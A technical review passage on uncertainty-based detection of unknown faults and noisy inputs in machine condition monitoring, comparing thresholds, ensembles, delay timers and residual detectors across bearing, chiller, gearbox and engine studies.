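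The interquartile rule is practical because it requires no examples of unknown faults, but it does not fix the share of familiar windows it flags. It would flag about 0.35% of them if their scores followed a bell curve, and 4.8% if the scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. A confident network's entropies tend to cluster near zero with a long tail. In the bearing tests reported in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024), the rule flagged 10.3% of familiar windows even with the best ensemble.

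Jalayer and colleagues propose choosing the threshold that maximises the F1 score on validation data instead:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Here *TP* is the number of unfamiliar windows the system flags, *FP* is the number of familiar windows it flags, and *FN* is the number of unfamiliar windows it accepts. With the same ensemble, this rule flagged only 1.8% of familiar windows, but the share of unfamiliar windows flagged also fell, from 97.5% to 89.1%.

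The F1 rule requires windows already known to be unfamiliar, because *TP* and *FN* can't be counted without them. In these tests, the validation set contained the same fault type that the test set treated as unknown. A plant would have to use a stand-in, such as a simulated fault or a known fault left out of training. The threshold would then be fitted to the stand-in, and a real unknown fault may produce lower scores.

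A statistical test can also automate the decision. *An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* (2025) takes this approach with a Bayesian network and names the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In general, the engineer chooses a false-positive probability *α* and sets the threshold so that familiar data exceed it with that probability. If successive test results were independent, a false detection would occur on average once every 1/*α* tests.

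In live monitoring, successive results are rarely independent. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that when they are correlated, the average time to the first false detection is longer than 1/*α*. The threshold is then stricter than the engineer intended, and the detector may miss far more real changes without anyone noticing. Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from held-out data and adds a formal guarantee, but that guarantee too depends on how the data were collected.

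### Training a network to withhold answers

The threshold can also become part of training. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, give a classifier with *C* classes an extra output *r*, a reserve for withholding its answer. All *C* + 1 outputs add up to one. For each training sample, the network maximises

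log(*k* × *p*(correct class) + *r*).

This works like a bet in which probability placed on the correct class returns *k* times the stake, probability placed on a wrong class is lost, and probability in the reserve comes back unchanged. If *k* is below 1, even a correct bet loses, so the best strategy is to keep everything in reserve. If *k* is above *C*, an even bet on every class is certain to return more than the reserve, so the network never withholds an answer. Butt and colleagues prove that *k* is useful only between 1 and *C*.

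With two classes and *k* = 1.5, the optimal output for a window with a 90% true probability of a fault is 0.7 on "faulty" and 0.3 in reserve. At 80%, the optimal output is 0.4 on "faulty" and 0.6 in reserve. If the system accepts an answer only when the class output exceeds the reserve, as in the paper's illustration, it accepts answers with a true probability above 83%. Raising *k* to 1.9 lowers this limit to 76%. The method is cost-sensitive because *k* sets the penalty for withholding an answer relative to the penalty for an error, but in this form it penalizes missed faults and false alarms equally.

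Butt and colleagues tested the method on 266,170 reports about medical devices from a US Food and Drug Administration database. The classifier used the text to label each event as a malfunction, a basic injury, a serious injury or a death. With about 10% of answers withheld, accuracy rose from 94.68% to 97.23%. Based on these figures, about 28% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so the method tended to withhold answers on the more difficult reports. On simulated circuit-board defects, withholding just under 10% of answers cut the error rate by 63%. When the classes overlapped more, the reduction was only 19%.

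The reports are text rather than sensor readings, and Butt and colleagues caution that near-duplicates may be in both the training and test sets. The word "epistemic" in the title is also a problem, because the optimal reserve depends on the true class probabilities, which describe how ambiguous a window is. In the paper's illustration, the network withheld its answers near the boundaries between known classes. The loss does not train it to withhold an answer on a fault type missing from the training data, so a plant would still need another check for unfamiliar inputs.

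### Why most flags are false when surprises are rare

Most experiments contain many unfamiliar windows, but a working machine may produce hardly any. Suppose 100 of 100,000 windows are unfamiliar and the two pairs of rates from the bearing tests hold.

| | Interquartile rule | F1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfamiliar windows flagged | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| Share of familiar windows flagged | 10.3% | 1.8% |
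| Flags on the 100 unfamiliar windows | 97.5 | 89.1 |
| Flags on the 99,900 familiar windows | 10,290 | 1,798 |
| Total flags | about 10,390 | about 1,890 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 4.7% |

At 85 milliseconds each, 100,000 back-to-back windows last less than two and a half hours. The interquartile rule would raise more than one flag per second. A person who spent a minute on each flag would need about 173 hours to check them all, compared with 31 hours under the F1 rule.

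The detector's ability to recognise unfamiliar windows is the same as in the experiment, and only their frequency has changed. If *π* is the fraction of windows that are unfamiliar, the share of flags that are right is

*π* × *d* / [*π* × *d* + (1 − *π*) × *a*],

where *d* is the share of unfamiliar windows flagged and *a* the share of familiar ones. The bearing tests had five familiar windows for every unfamiliar one, and at that ratio 91% of the F1 rule's flags would be right. To make half of them right when only one window in a thousand is unfamiliar, the system would have to flag no more than 0.09% of familiar windows, a twentieth of the rate in the tests.

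The ratio also affects the choice of threshold. F1 gives equal weight to each false flag and each miss, so a validation set in which a sixth of the windows are unfamiliar leads to a lower threshold than a realistic set would. Engineers could correct for this by giving familiar windows more weight when computing F1, if they can estimate how rare unfamiliar windows are in practice.

A threshold can be right even if few of its flags are correct. The interquartile rule finds about eight more unfamiliar windows than the F1 rule but raises 8,500 more flags, or about 1,000 for each additional window found. This might be worthwhile if a missed window could lead to a crash and a check is cheap and automatic. Jalayer and colleagues accept the stricter threshold for critical applications but consider the F1 rule more pragmatic because human checks are expensive.

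### Requiring several flags in a row

A real fault usually lasts for many windows, so a system can wait for several flags in a row before it alerts anyone. Process engineers call this a delay timer. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) derives the average delay it causes, assuming that the samples are independent. If they are, three familiar windows in a row, each with a 1.8% chance of a flag, have a 0.0006% chance of all being flagged. Under the same assumption, a detector that flags 89.1% of unfamiliar windows would take 3.8 windows on average, or about a third of a second, to flag three in a row.

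But neighbouring windows are not independent, so whatever caused one false flag will often cause the next. The table shows how many of 99,900 familiar windows would lead the system to raise an alert if windows were independent, and if a false flag were followed by another 80% of the time.

| Flags required in a row | Independent windows | Another flag follows 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,798 | 1,798 |
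| 2 | 32 | 1,439 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1,151 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 737 |

With correlated windows, waiting for three flags removes about a third of the false alerts instead of nearly all of them. A longer wait can work if the disturbance is brief. In this example, requiring 35 flags in a row would bring the number of false alerts below one and take only three seconds. But if a new load causes the flags, they may continue for hours, and no practical delay will remove them.

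Published systems do not always allow for correlation between consecutive windows. *MEDIC* (2025), which describes a monitor for the quality of data from particle colliders, reports a false-positive rate of about 18% per window and predicts that it will fall exponentially when several consecutive windows have to agree. That may be true, but the rate of decrease depends on the correlation. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017), in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes*, note that signals in real plants are often correlated and change their behaviour over time, and that automatic control creates strong correlations. They therefore replace the usual definitions of false-alarm and missed-alarm rates and design the timer for the worst case as well as the expected one.

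Hospital monitors give an idea of the effect in practice. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care study in which a 14-second delay reduced false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay by 67%. Among 316,688 alarms from trauma patients, a 2-second delay would have removed 25% and a 5-second delay 49%. The trauma figures fit an exponential decline of about 13% per second, which is far slower than the decline in the independent column of the table. Patient alarms may behave differently from bearing alarms, but these measured reductions are substantial, though not close to total.

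The delay also reduces warning time. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025), which concerns surges of liquid, suggests requiring two to four consecutive detections as a starting point. With one sample every five minutes, that takes 10 to 20 minutes, which could be acceptable for a slow process but too long for a gearbox close to failure.

When flags persist because conditions have changed, a second kind of evidence may help more than waiting. *SPECTRA* (2026), a monitor for structures, requires several alarmed windows in a row, and counts a window only if the measured response also disagrees with a physical model of the healthy structure. A harmless change in operation can then raise the statistical score without triggering the alarm, though this protection depends on the quality of the physical model. Whatever rule a plant uses, it is safer to count runs of false flags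 in long healthy recordings than to calculate their rate by multiplying the single-window rate by itself.

### False alerts and the people who check them

Calculations of selective risk often treat an error as caught once the system has sent it to a person. That assumes the person has time to look and still takes the flags seriously. *Merlion* (2021), which describes a software library for time series, warns that many false positives tire investigators and can make the system seem unreliable. It recommends alerting someone only after two high scores within a short period, such as an hour, and suppressing repeats that probably come from the same incident. In the correlated example above, the 1,798 false flags form about 360 runs, so suppressing repeats would reduce false alerts by about 80%.

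According to Tulsyan and colleagues, investigators and others have partly blamed badly designed alarm systems for accidents including the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, the 2005 Buncefield fire and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

False alerts were still a problem in aviation in 2026. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) reports that maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. AFI KLM E&M's *Prognos® for Aircraft* describes the Air France-KLM group's own system, in which specialists evaluate each alert before they recommend an inspection, a repair or the removal of a part. Boeing says it works with airlines to change the logic and frequency of its alerts to "reduce clutter". Both companies sell these services, so their accounts are better evidence of how they handle alerts than of how well the alerts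 work.

A false alert can cost far more than a correct one saves. McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* describes a manufacturer whose machines needed servicing about four times a year, at around $1,500 each time. Its algorithm predicted a quarter of the breakdowns and saved just over 10% on each, or roughly $150, but had a false-positive rate of about 10%. A false alert that leads to an unnecessary service at full price cancels the savings from about ten correct predictions. The tradeoff between false alerts and missed breakdowns is very different when a breakdown can kill people.

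In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, three Boeing engineers (Sindewald, Latini and Rice, 2025) describe managing a catalogue of thousands of alerts in more detail. They warn that keeping obsolete alerts can cause "operator fatigue and distrust". An alert can become false because the machine has improved. For example, one group of alerts looked for a torn seal in a valve that controls cooling air on the 737 MAX. The supplier then modified the valve, which made the alerts obsolete on every aircraft with the new version. Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that report the change, a process that has already taken years.

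Sindewald and colleagues recommend tracking how many alerts each type raises per flight and what share of those alerts airlines act on. They calculate precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of faults found) only for the alert types that perform worst on these measures, because both take more effort to assess. This is sensible with thousands of alerts, but an airline may ignore a correct alert because it has no spare part, or act on a false one. The share of alerts acted on also doesn't account for faults that raised no alert, so an alert type could score very well while missing most of the faults it was designed to find.

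## Tests with unseen faults and added sensor noise

To measure how many unfamiliar windows a system fails to flag, researchers need windows that they know are unfamiliar. They usually leave one fault type out of the training data and then test the network on it, or add artificial noise to windows of a familiar kind. They then measure the share of unfamiliar windows that the system flags and the share of familiar windows that it flags by mistake. Both matter because, as *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) notes, false flags add to operators' work and missed unknown faults can lead to wrong decisions.

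### Six classes withheld in turn

In 2024, Jalayer and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of this kind for rotating machines. They used Case Western recordings of a healthy bearing, an inner-ring fault, a ball fault and outer-ring faults in three positions relative to the load. Each of these six classes supplied 2,624 windows of 512 readings, with each window lasting about 43 milliseconds. In each of six rounds, they trained models on five classes and treated the sixth as unknown.

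The tests compared four detectors. One used Monte Carlo dropout and another was a Bayesian network, each run ten times per window. The other two were ensembles of four networks. The uniform ensemble used one design for all four, while the mixed ensemble had two networks of that design and two of another. All four detectors raised a flag when the entropy of the average prediction passed a threshold. The table gives the results under the interquartile rule.

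| Class withheld from training | Dropout | Bayesian network | Uniform ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41.4% | 41.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Inner-ring fault | 81.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Ball fault | 54.9% | 47.0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Outer-ring fault, centred | 80.1% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Outer-ring fault, orthogonal | 81.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outer-ring fault, opposite | 88.6% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
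| **Average share of unfamiliar windows flagged** | 71.4% | 70.4% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| **Average share of familiar windows flagged** | 9.0% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

The mixed ensemble found far more unfamiliar windows than dropout with almost the same share of false flags, so a lower threshold cannot explain its lead. It was also the most consistent, flagging at least 93.1% of unfamiliar windows in every round, while dropout and the Bayesian network each missed more than half in at least one round. The mixed ensemble also led under the F1 rule, flagging 89.1% of unfamiliar windows, compared with 80.2% for the uniform ensemble, 67.4% for dropout and 61.0% for the Bayesian network.

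The detectors also differed in their layers, so the method of estimating uncertainty may not explain the whole gap. The ensembles processed the test set in about 5.5 seconds, compared with 14 to 15 seconds for the other two, because they ran four networks per window instead of making ten runs.

Some of the withheld classes do not represent an unknown fault well. A plant nearly always has healthy recordings, so the round that withheld them is artificial. Excluding that round raises dropout's average to 77.4% and the Bayesian network's to 76.2%, but hardly changes the ensembles' averages. In three other rounds, the "unknown" was an outer-ring fault in a new position, and the training data still contained outer-ring faults in the other two positions. Only the inner-ring and ball rounds withheld a whole fault type, and the mixed ensemble flagged 95.8% and 93.1% in those rounds, respectively.

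### Noise at three strengths

In a second set of tests, Jalayer and colleagues trained on clean windows and added noise to 20% of the validation and test windows. They used Gaussian noise, impulse noise (sudden spikes, as from a shock) and two skewed kinds named after the Rayleigh and Weibull distributions. They measured its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power).

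At a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels ("strong" noise), the noise has about three times the power of the signal. At 0 decibels the two have equal power, and at 5 decibels ("slight" noise) the noise has about a third of the signal's power. The table averages the results over the four kinds of noise, again under the interquartile rule.

| | Dropout | Bayesian network | Uniform ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
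|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise flagged | 74% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| Medium noise flagged | 47% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Slight noise flagged | 26% | 25% | 56% | 54% |
| Clean windows flagged | 10.1% | 10.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% |

The mixed ensemble flagged every window with strong Weibull or Rayleigh noise, but only 47.6% of those with slight impulse noise. The uniform ensemble seems to match the mixed one at slight noise, but it flagged twice as many clean windows.

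Even with the F1 rule, the weaker methods separated noisy windows from clean ones poorly. With slight Gaussian noise, dropout flagged 37.8% of noisy windows and 26.0% of clean ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of noise. The Bayesian network did little better with slight Weibull noise, flagging 42.4% of noisy windows and 29.4% of clean ones.

Jalayer and colleagues present the noise tests as tests of aleatoric uncertainty. However, the networks were trained without noisy windows, so some of the extra entropy probably comes from unfamiliar input, and training on noisy windows could reduce it. The tests are better evidence about a sensor that deteriorates after installation than about noise present from the start.

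### Overlapping windows and shared bearings

The way the study split its data makes some of these figures too favourable. Each window of 512 readings starts only 200 readings after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 312 readings, or 61% of their content. Jalayer and colleagues assigned 70% of the windows to training at random. For a test window from the middle of a recording, there is therefore a 91% chance that at least one of its two nearest neighbours was in the training set. The chance rises to 99% when the next two neighbours, which share 112 readings with it, are included.

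The overlap mainly affects the familiar windows. The networks had already trained on most of the readings in these windows, so they assigned nearly all the probability to one class. In the round that withheld the healthy class, the mixed ensemble's interquartile threshold was 0.0001 nats, which flags any window whose most likely class has an average probability below about 99.999%. A new recording of the same bearing would probably produce somewhat higher entropies, and many of its windows could exceed this threshold. The 10.3% false-flag rate therefore probably underestimates the rate in a plant.

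The withheld class has no windows in the training set, so overlap cannot directly inflate its 97.5% detection rate. But that rate depends on the same low threshold. If engineers raised the threshold to keep false flags at 10% on new recordings, the system would miss more unknown faults.

A simulation by Vieira and colleagues shows that test accuracy can mislead when the training and test samples come from the same bearings. They generated 48 bearings with three features that indicated a fault, plus one feature for each bearing that only identified that bearing. No classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy using the fault features alone. A logistic regression exceeded this limit on new samples from the training bearings because it had learned to recognise those bearings.

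The real recordings show a similar problem. Vieira and colleagues tested only on bearings that were not in the training data. On the Case Western set, a deep network's AUROC, averaged over fault types, was between 63% and 75%, depending on how they presented the signal, while a random forest with hand-designed features reached 85%. These figures measure how well the models find faults, not how well they flag unfamiliar windows, but they suggest that a network's certainty about a familiar bearing may not carry over to a new one.

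The bearings also complicate the results for unknown faults. In the Case Western set, each combination of fault type and size is a different physical bearing, so withholding a fault type also withholds its bearings. The ensemble may have reacted to the unfamiliar bearing as much as to the unfamiliar fault. To separate the two, researchers would need to check that the system does not flag a new healthy bearing, but Case Western has only one pair of healthy bearings. A newer set from the University of Ottawa would suit this test better because it has 20 bearings, each recorded before and after its fault developed. Jalayer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one data set and name the Ottawa set as a next step.

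All the faults also came from one rig, and the experimenters made them by electrical machining. A real unknown fault could be easier to flag if it looked less like the training data, or harder if it resembled a healthy bearing. Vieira and colleagues cite earlier work at Paderborn University in which networks trained on artificial damage generalised poorly to natural damage. The mixed ensemble's lead over dropout is fairly convincing, since all four detectors had the same advantages, but its 97.5% result is much weaker evidence of how well it would detect faults in a plant.

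### Earlier tests with a Bayesian network and ensembles

Zhou and colleagues tested a Bayesian convolutional network in 2021 on an older Ottawa data set in which the shaft speed varied. They trained it on healthy bearings and bearings with inner-ring, outer-ring or combined faults, and withheld ball faults. For each window they drew 100 sets of weights and computed several scores, including the entropy and the class-wise range. To calculate the class-wise range, they found the gap between the highest and lowest probability for each class across the 100 draws, then took the largest gap. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar windows from familiar ones.

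| Unfamiliar input | Entropy | Class-wise range |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Ball fault | 0.895 | 0.865 |
| Sensor bias | 0.905 | 0.953 |
| Sensor drift | 0.862 | 0.915 |
| Sensor scaling fault | 0.823 | 0.907 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 0.999 | 0.994 |

Random numbers were very easy to detect, so detecting them is little evidence that the method can detect unseen faults. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar windows overlapped heavily for the ball fault. That fault was also not entirely new, because the bearings with combined faults had damaged balls too.

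No score was best in every test. Entropy was better than the class-wise range for the ball fault but worse for three of the four sensor faults, so an engineer who chose a score by testing it on one kind of fault could choose the wrong one for another. These results may also be too favourable. The windows did not overlap, but the sizes of the training and test sets imply that some recordings were used in both.

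A year later, Han and Li tested their deep ensemble in two case studies with unseen machine faults and reported significant advantages in diagnosing unfamiliar samples. In *Trustworthy Diagnostics With Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Zhang, Wang, Han and colleagues trained networks with different activation functions, the formulas that determine each unit's output, and kept a subset with high consistency and low similarity as their ensemble. They reported that it accurately identified unknown faults in two gearbox data sets. The mixed ensemble's lead over the uniform one in the Case Western tests also fits the idea that variety among members helps.

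It is less clear that Bayesian networks have caught up. In 2025, *An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* still described existing Bayesian methods as limited in how accurately they quantify uncertainty under unknown conditions. It reported more precise estimates on two data sets after changing how the Kullback–Leibler term is weighted in training and how uncertainty is divided into parts.

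### Slight and unknown faults in a chiller

A fault of a known type can still be unfamiliar if it is much milder than the training examples. *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* examined this in 2019 with recordings from a large water-cooled chiller, which supplies cold water for air conditioning. The data contained six faults, such as a refrigerant leak and reduced water flow, at four severity levels. The networks trained only on data from normal operation and the most severe faults.

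At the mildest level, both an ordinary network and a dropout network gave the wrong answer for all six faults, often with high confidence. In three of the six cases, the answer was "normal". The ordinary network's list of suspects, which contained every label with a probability above 20%, included the correct fault in only 2 of 12 cases across the two mildest levels. The dropout network's list also contained labels whose probability varied a lot between runs, and it included the correct fault in all 12 cases.

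This is a large improvement, but the lists were long. They contained two to four of the seven possible labels and included "normal" in nine of the 12 cases. The rule also added a label whenever its standard deviation exceeded 10% of the total over all labels. A label can meet this threshold even when every standard deviation is tiny, so a healthy chiller could also get a fault on its list. The study does not report how often this happened in healthy operation, which an operator would need to know to judge how much a listed fault means.

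Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, used the same chiller data but withheld one fault type, excess oil, completely. Because a classifier may discard information that would reveal a new fault, they trained a second version to reconstruct its input as well, minimising

loss = classification loss + *β* × reconstruction error,

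where the second term applies only to normal data and *β* was 1. The table gives the share of windows on which each version raised an alarm.

| | Dropout classifier | With reconstruction task |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation (false alarms) | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Mildest level of known faults | 50.3% | 61.8% |
| Second level | 70.3% | 71.6% |
| Third level | 89.6% | 92.1% |
| Most severe level (in training) | 100% | 100% |
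| Excess oil (withheld) | 13.3% | 99.9% |

The plain dropout classifier missed nearly seven in eight windows with the unknown fault, although it recognised every severe known fault. Adding the reconstruction task almost eliminated these misses without causing more false alarms. The gain for mild faults was much smaller, so a method that detects an unknown fault may still miss the early stage of a known one.

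The 99.9% figure warrants some caution. The earlier chiller study excluded excess oil because previous research had found limitations in those recordings. If they differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the oil, the network may have detected that difference instead. Jin and colleagues also split the data at random, so training and test windows could have come from the same runs.

### Newer tests on gearboxes and a wind turbine

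More recent tests have gone beyond a single missing fault. In *Collaborative and trustworthy fault diagnosis for mechanical systems*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Bayesian networks on five bearing conditions in a gearbox, then tested them on gear conditions as well. When the system could not label windows as unknown, it gave every gear window a bearing label, and the F1 score was 57.1%. Allowing it to label windows with high epistemic uncertainty as unknown raised the score to 84.2%.

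Xu and colleagues raised the F1 score further, to 93.0%, by changing how they combined three networks that each analysed the vibration at a different level of smoothing. For each window, they used the output of the network with the lowest epistemic uncertainty instead of merging the outputs directly. They then ran the flagged windows through a second set of networks, trained on gear conditions, which left only 103 for a person to check.

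However, one of the five gear conditions was "healthy", so the test counted it as correct when the system flagged healthy gears as unknown, even though it had trained on recordings of healthy bearings. If both sets of healthy recordings came from a sound gearbox, an operator would regard those flags as false alarms. As with the Case Western bearings, the networks may partly have detected that the recordings came from a different set.

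Xu and colleagues also used recordings of natural damage in a wind turbine gearbox. In one test, they trained on healthy recordings from the first two days and treated damage recorded on days three to ten as unknown. They acknowledge that performance on the unknown data remained limited, which they attribute to changes in the data over time. This result deserves more weight than the earlier gearbox score because the damage was real and the test data was recorded on later days than the training data.

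The noise test measured accuracy instead of flags. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal, an ordinary convolutional network classified about 45% of windows correctly, while the paper's three versions all exceeded 60%. This is a useful gain, but a system that is wrong on up to four windows in ten still needs a way to identify its wrong answers.

*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) combines unknown faults with a change of speed and uses distances between features instead of entropy. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances from a window to the nearest and second-nearest known class, it calls the window unknown when either

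*d*₁/*d*₂ > 0.3 or *d*₁ > 3*σ*,

where *σ* is the spread of the nearest class. The first condition catches windows that lie between two classes, and the second catches windows far from all of them. A window at a distance of 2 from one class and 4 from another has a ratio of 0.5, so the system rejects it even if it lies well within the usual spread of the nearest class. The limit of 0.3 came from a sensitivity analysis, so another machine may need a different one. The Case Western classes in this study also separate faults by size, so a withheld class can be a familiar fault with a different diameter.

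Test designs have not routinely improved along with the methods. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025. Eight split their windows at random, nine split them by a condition such as load, and one did not describe its split. Most reported accuracies above 98%. An earlier review they cite found the same kind of weakness in the test designs of 40 of 41 studies that used the Case Western data.

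### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

All these tests score a system on how well it flags unfamiliar windows, but an operator mainly needs to know which answers are wrong. For a withheld fault, flagging unfamiliar windows is nearly the same as flagging wrong answers, because the network has no correct label to give. Even then, some errors matter more than others. A network that mistakes an outer-ring fault in a new position for one in a familiar position still raises an alarm and names the right part, but if it labels the fault "healthy", it raises no alarm. Jalayer and colleagues count both errors as unflagged in their tables.

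With added noise, a score's ability to detect noisy windows can differ widely from its ability to detect wrong answers. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 noisy windows correctly. A score that flags all 1,000 detects the noise perfectly but also flags 900 correct answers. Another score might flag only 120 windows, or 12%, but include 90 of the 100 errors. The mixed ensemble's 54% at slight noise could therefore reflect a serious weakness or a reasonable tolerance of harmless noise. To tell which, researchers would have to report how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

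A threshold chosen to limit errors on familiar data can also be unsuitable for detecting new faults. Zhou and colleagues allowed a 3% error rate among accepted validation windows from familiar data, which gave an entropy threshold of 1.005 bits. The maximum for four classes is 2 bits. A window with a 50% probability of "healthy" and 50% of an inner-ring fault has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, so the system would accept it. Such windows may be rare enough in familiar data to keep the error rate below 3%, but a new fault could produce many of them.

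When every input is unfamiliar, detecting unfamiliarity no longer helps to decide which answers to accept. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues compared five scores at a shaft speed missing from the training data. They used the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The entropy of their combined classifier scored 0.392. The logistic regression alone, which was also more accurate at the new speed, scored 0.377 using its own confidence to rank its own answers. Disagreement among the combined models, which engineers often use as a sign of unfamiliar input, scored worst at 0.445.

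## Detectors that compare a prediction with a sensor reading

A residual-based detector can be trained without examples of faults. This is useful because a classifier needs examples of every fault it is supposed to name, and reliable machines rarely produce such examples. Engineers train a network on data from healthy operation to predict one sensor's reading from other signals, such as a bearing's temperature from the load, shaft speed and surrounding air temperature. The software raises an alarm if the residual, the actual reading minus the prediction, is too large. Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, trained such networks only on fault-free data and showed in a simulation that they could help to locate unknown faults.

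Residuals are rarely zero, even in a healthy machine. Mardt and Thielecke (2021), in *Robust Model-Based Fault Detection Using Monte-Carlo Methods and Highest Density Regions*, give three reasons: the model leaves out some effects, its parameters are uncertain and may change over time, and the sensors have errors. The detector therefore needs a tolerance. The simplest is a fixed one, such as the tolerance in *TARD* (2025), which is a multiple of the average residual in healthy operation, chosen by experiment as a compromise between false alarms and sensitivity. An adaptive tolerance widens when the prediction is less certain.

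### A rule that uses uncertainty twice

Mohammadi and colleagues use uncertainty both to set the tolerance and to veto the comparison when the input looks unfamiliar. If *σ*² is the ensemble's total variance (noise plus disagreement) and *U* is the part that comes from disagreement, the rule for a residual *r* and a limit *ε* is:

- If *U* > *ε*, the result is "out of range", however large the residual.
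- If *U* ≤ *ε* and |*r*| ≤ 2.576*σ*, the result is "no conclusion".
- If *U* ≤ *ε* and |*r*| > 2.576*σ*, the result is "fault detected".

The factor 2.576 gives a 1% false-alarm rate if the residuals are normally distributed, and about 1% of the training data exceed the limit *ε*. A small residual is reported as "no conclusion" rather than "healthy" because each comparison covers only part of the machine, and a fault elsewhere may not change the residual.

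Suppose four networks' predictions of a sensor reading average 10.05 and the sensor shows 10.90, so the residual is 0.85. The table shows how the tolerance depends on how closely the predictions agree.

| | Networks roughly agree | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 | 9.0, 10.0, 10.1, 11.1 |
| Noise variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance of the predictions (*U*) | 0.0325 | 0.5525 |
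| Tolerance (2.576*σ*) | 0.69 | 1.98 |
| Result without the veto | Alarm | No alarm |

The second case produces no alarm even without the veto, because disagreement also widens the tolerance. At this noise level, a residual of 0.85 stops triggering the alarm once *U* exceeds 0.069. The veto makes a difference for larger residuals. If the sensor showed 12.55, the residual of 2.5 would exceed even the wider tolerance, but a veto with a limit of, say, 0.1 would still suppress the alarm.

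Healthy residuals may not follow a bell curve. For example, if a valve with no position sensor can be open or closed, the residuals may cluster around two values. To handle such cases, Mardt and Thielecke simulate many residuals with randomly varied sensor errors and parameters, then check whether zero is among the most probable values, which may form several separate ranges. Distributionally robust thresholds instead allow for a family of residual distributions.

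### Results for two tanks, a truck and a petrol engine

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the rule on three systems. The first was a simulation of two connected water tanks with ten possible faults, such as leaks and partly blocked pipes. The second was a truck's system for injecting urea into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides, tested in a workshop with partly blocked components. The third was the air path of a turbocharged petrol engine on a test bench, with three sensor faults and a leak. Each system had several residuals, each meant to respond to some faults and ignore others.

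They compared the full method with versions that lacked the veto, the adaptive tolerance or both. The fixed tolerance gave a 1% false-alarm rate on the training data. For individual residuals, false alarms are largely responses to faults that the residual should ignore. In the two-tank system, the full method cut the false-alarm rate from 14.1% to 2.2% but raised missed detections from 21.1% to 43.8%. The adaptive tolerance alone raised missed detections only to 23.0%, so the veto caused nearly all of the increase. The other systems showed the same trade-off. In the truck, false alarms fell from 13.8% to 4.0% while missed detections rose from 51.1% to 72.9%. In the engine, false alarms fell from 4.8% to 0.4% while missed detections rose from 54.3% to 67.3%.

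The diagnosis combines all the residuals. An alarm on any one of them rules out "healthy", so a fault missed on one residual may still raise an alarm on another. The next table gives the results for the combined diagnosis. "SVM" stands for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training inputs and here replaces the ensemble's veto.

| | Neither | Adaptive tolerance only | Veto only | Both | Adaptive tolerance and SVM |
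|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two tanks:** false alarms | 4.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Missed detections | 14.2% | 15.1% | 15.7% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| Combined error | 4.2% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| **Truck:** false alarms | 15.0% | 3.8% | 11.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Missed detections | 36.5% | 47.9% | 41.9% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| Combined error | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| **Engine:** false alarms | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
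| Missed detections | 34.6% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Combined error | 2.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The adaptive tolerance accounted for most of the reduction in false alarms on healthy data. Adding the veto to it lowered the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points in every system, probably because the healthy test data resembled the training data and the veto had little to reject. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the veto would prevent false alarms in healthy but unfamiliar conditions.

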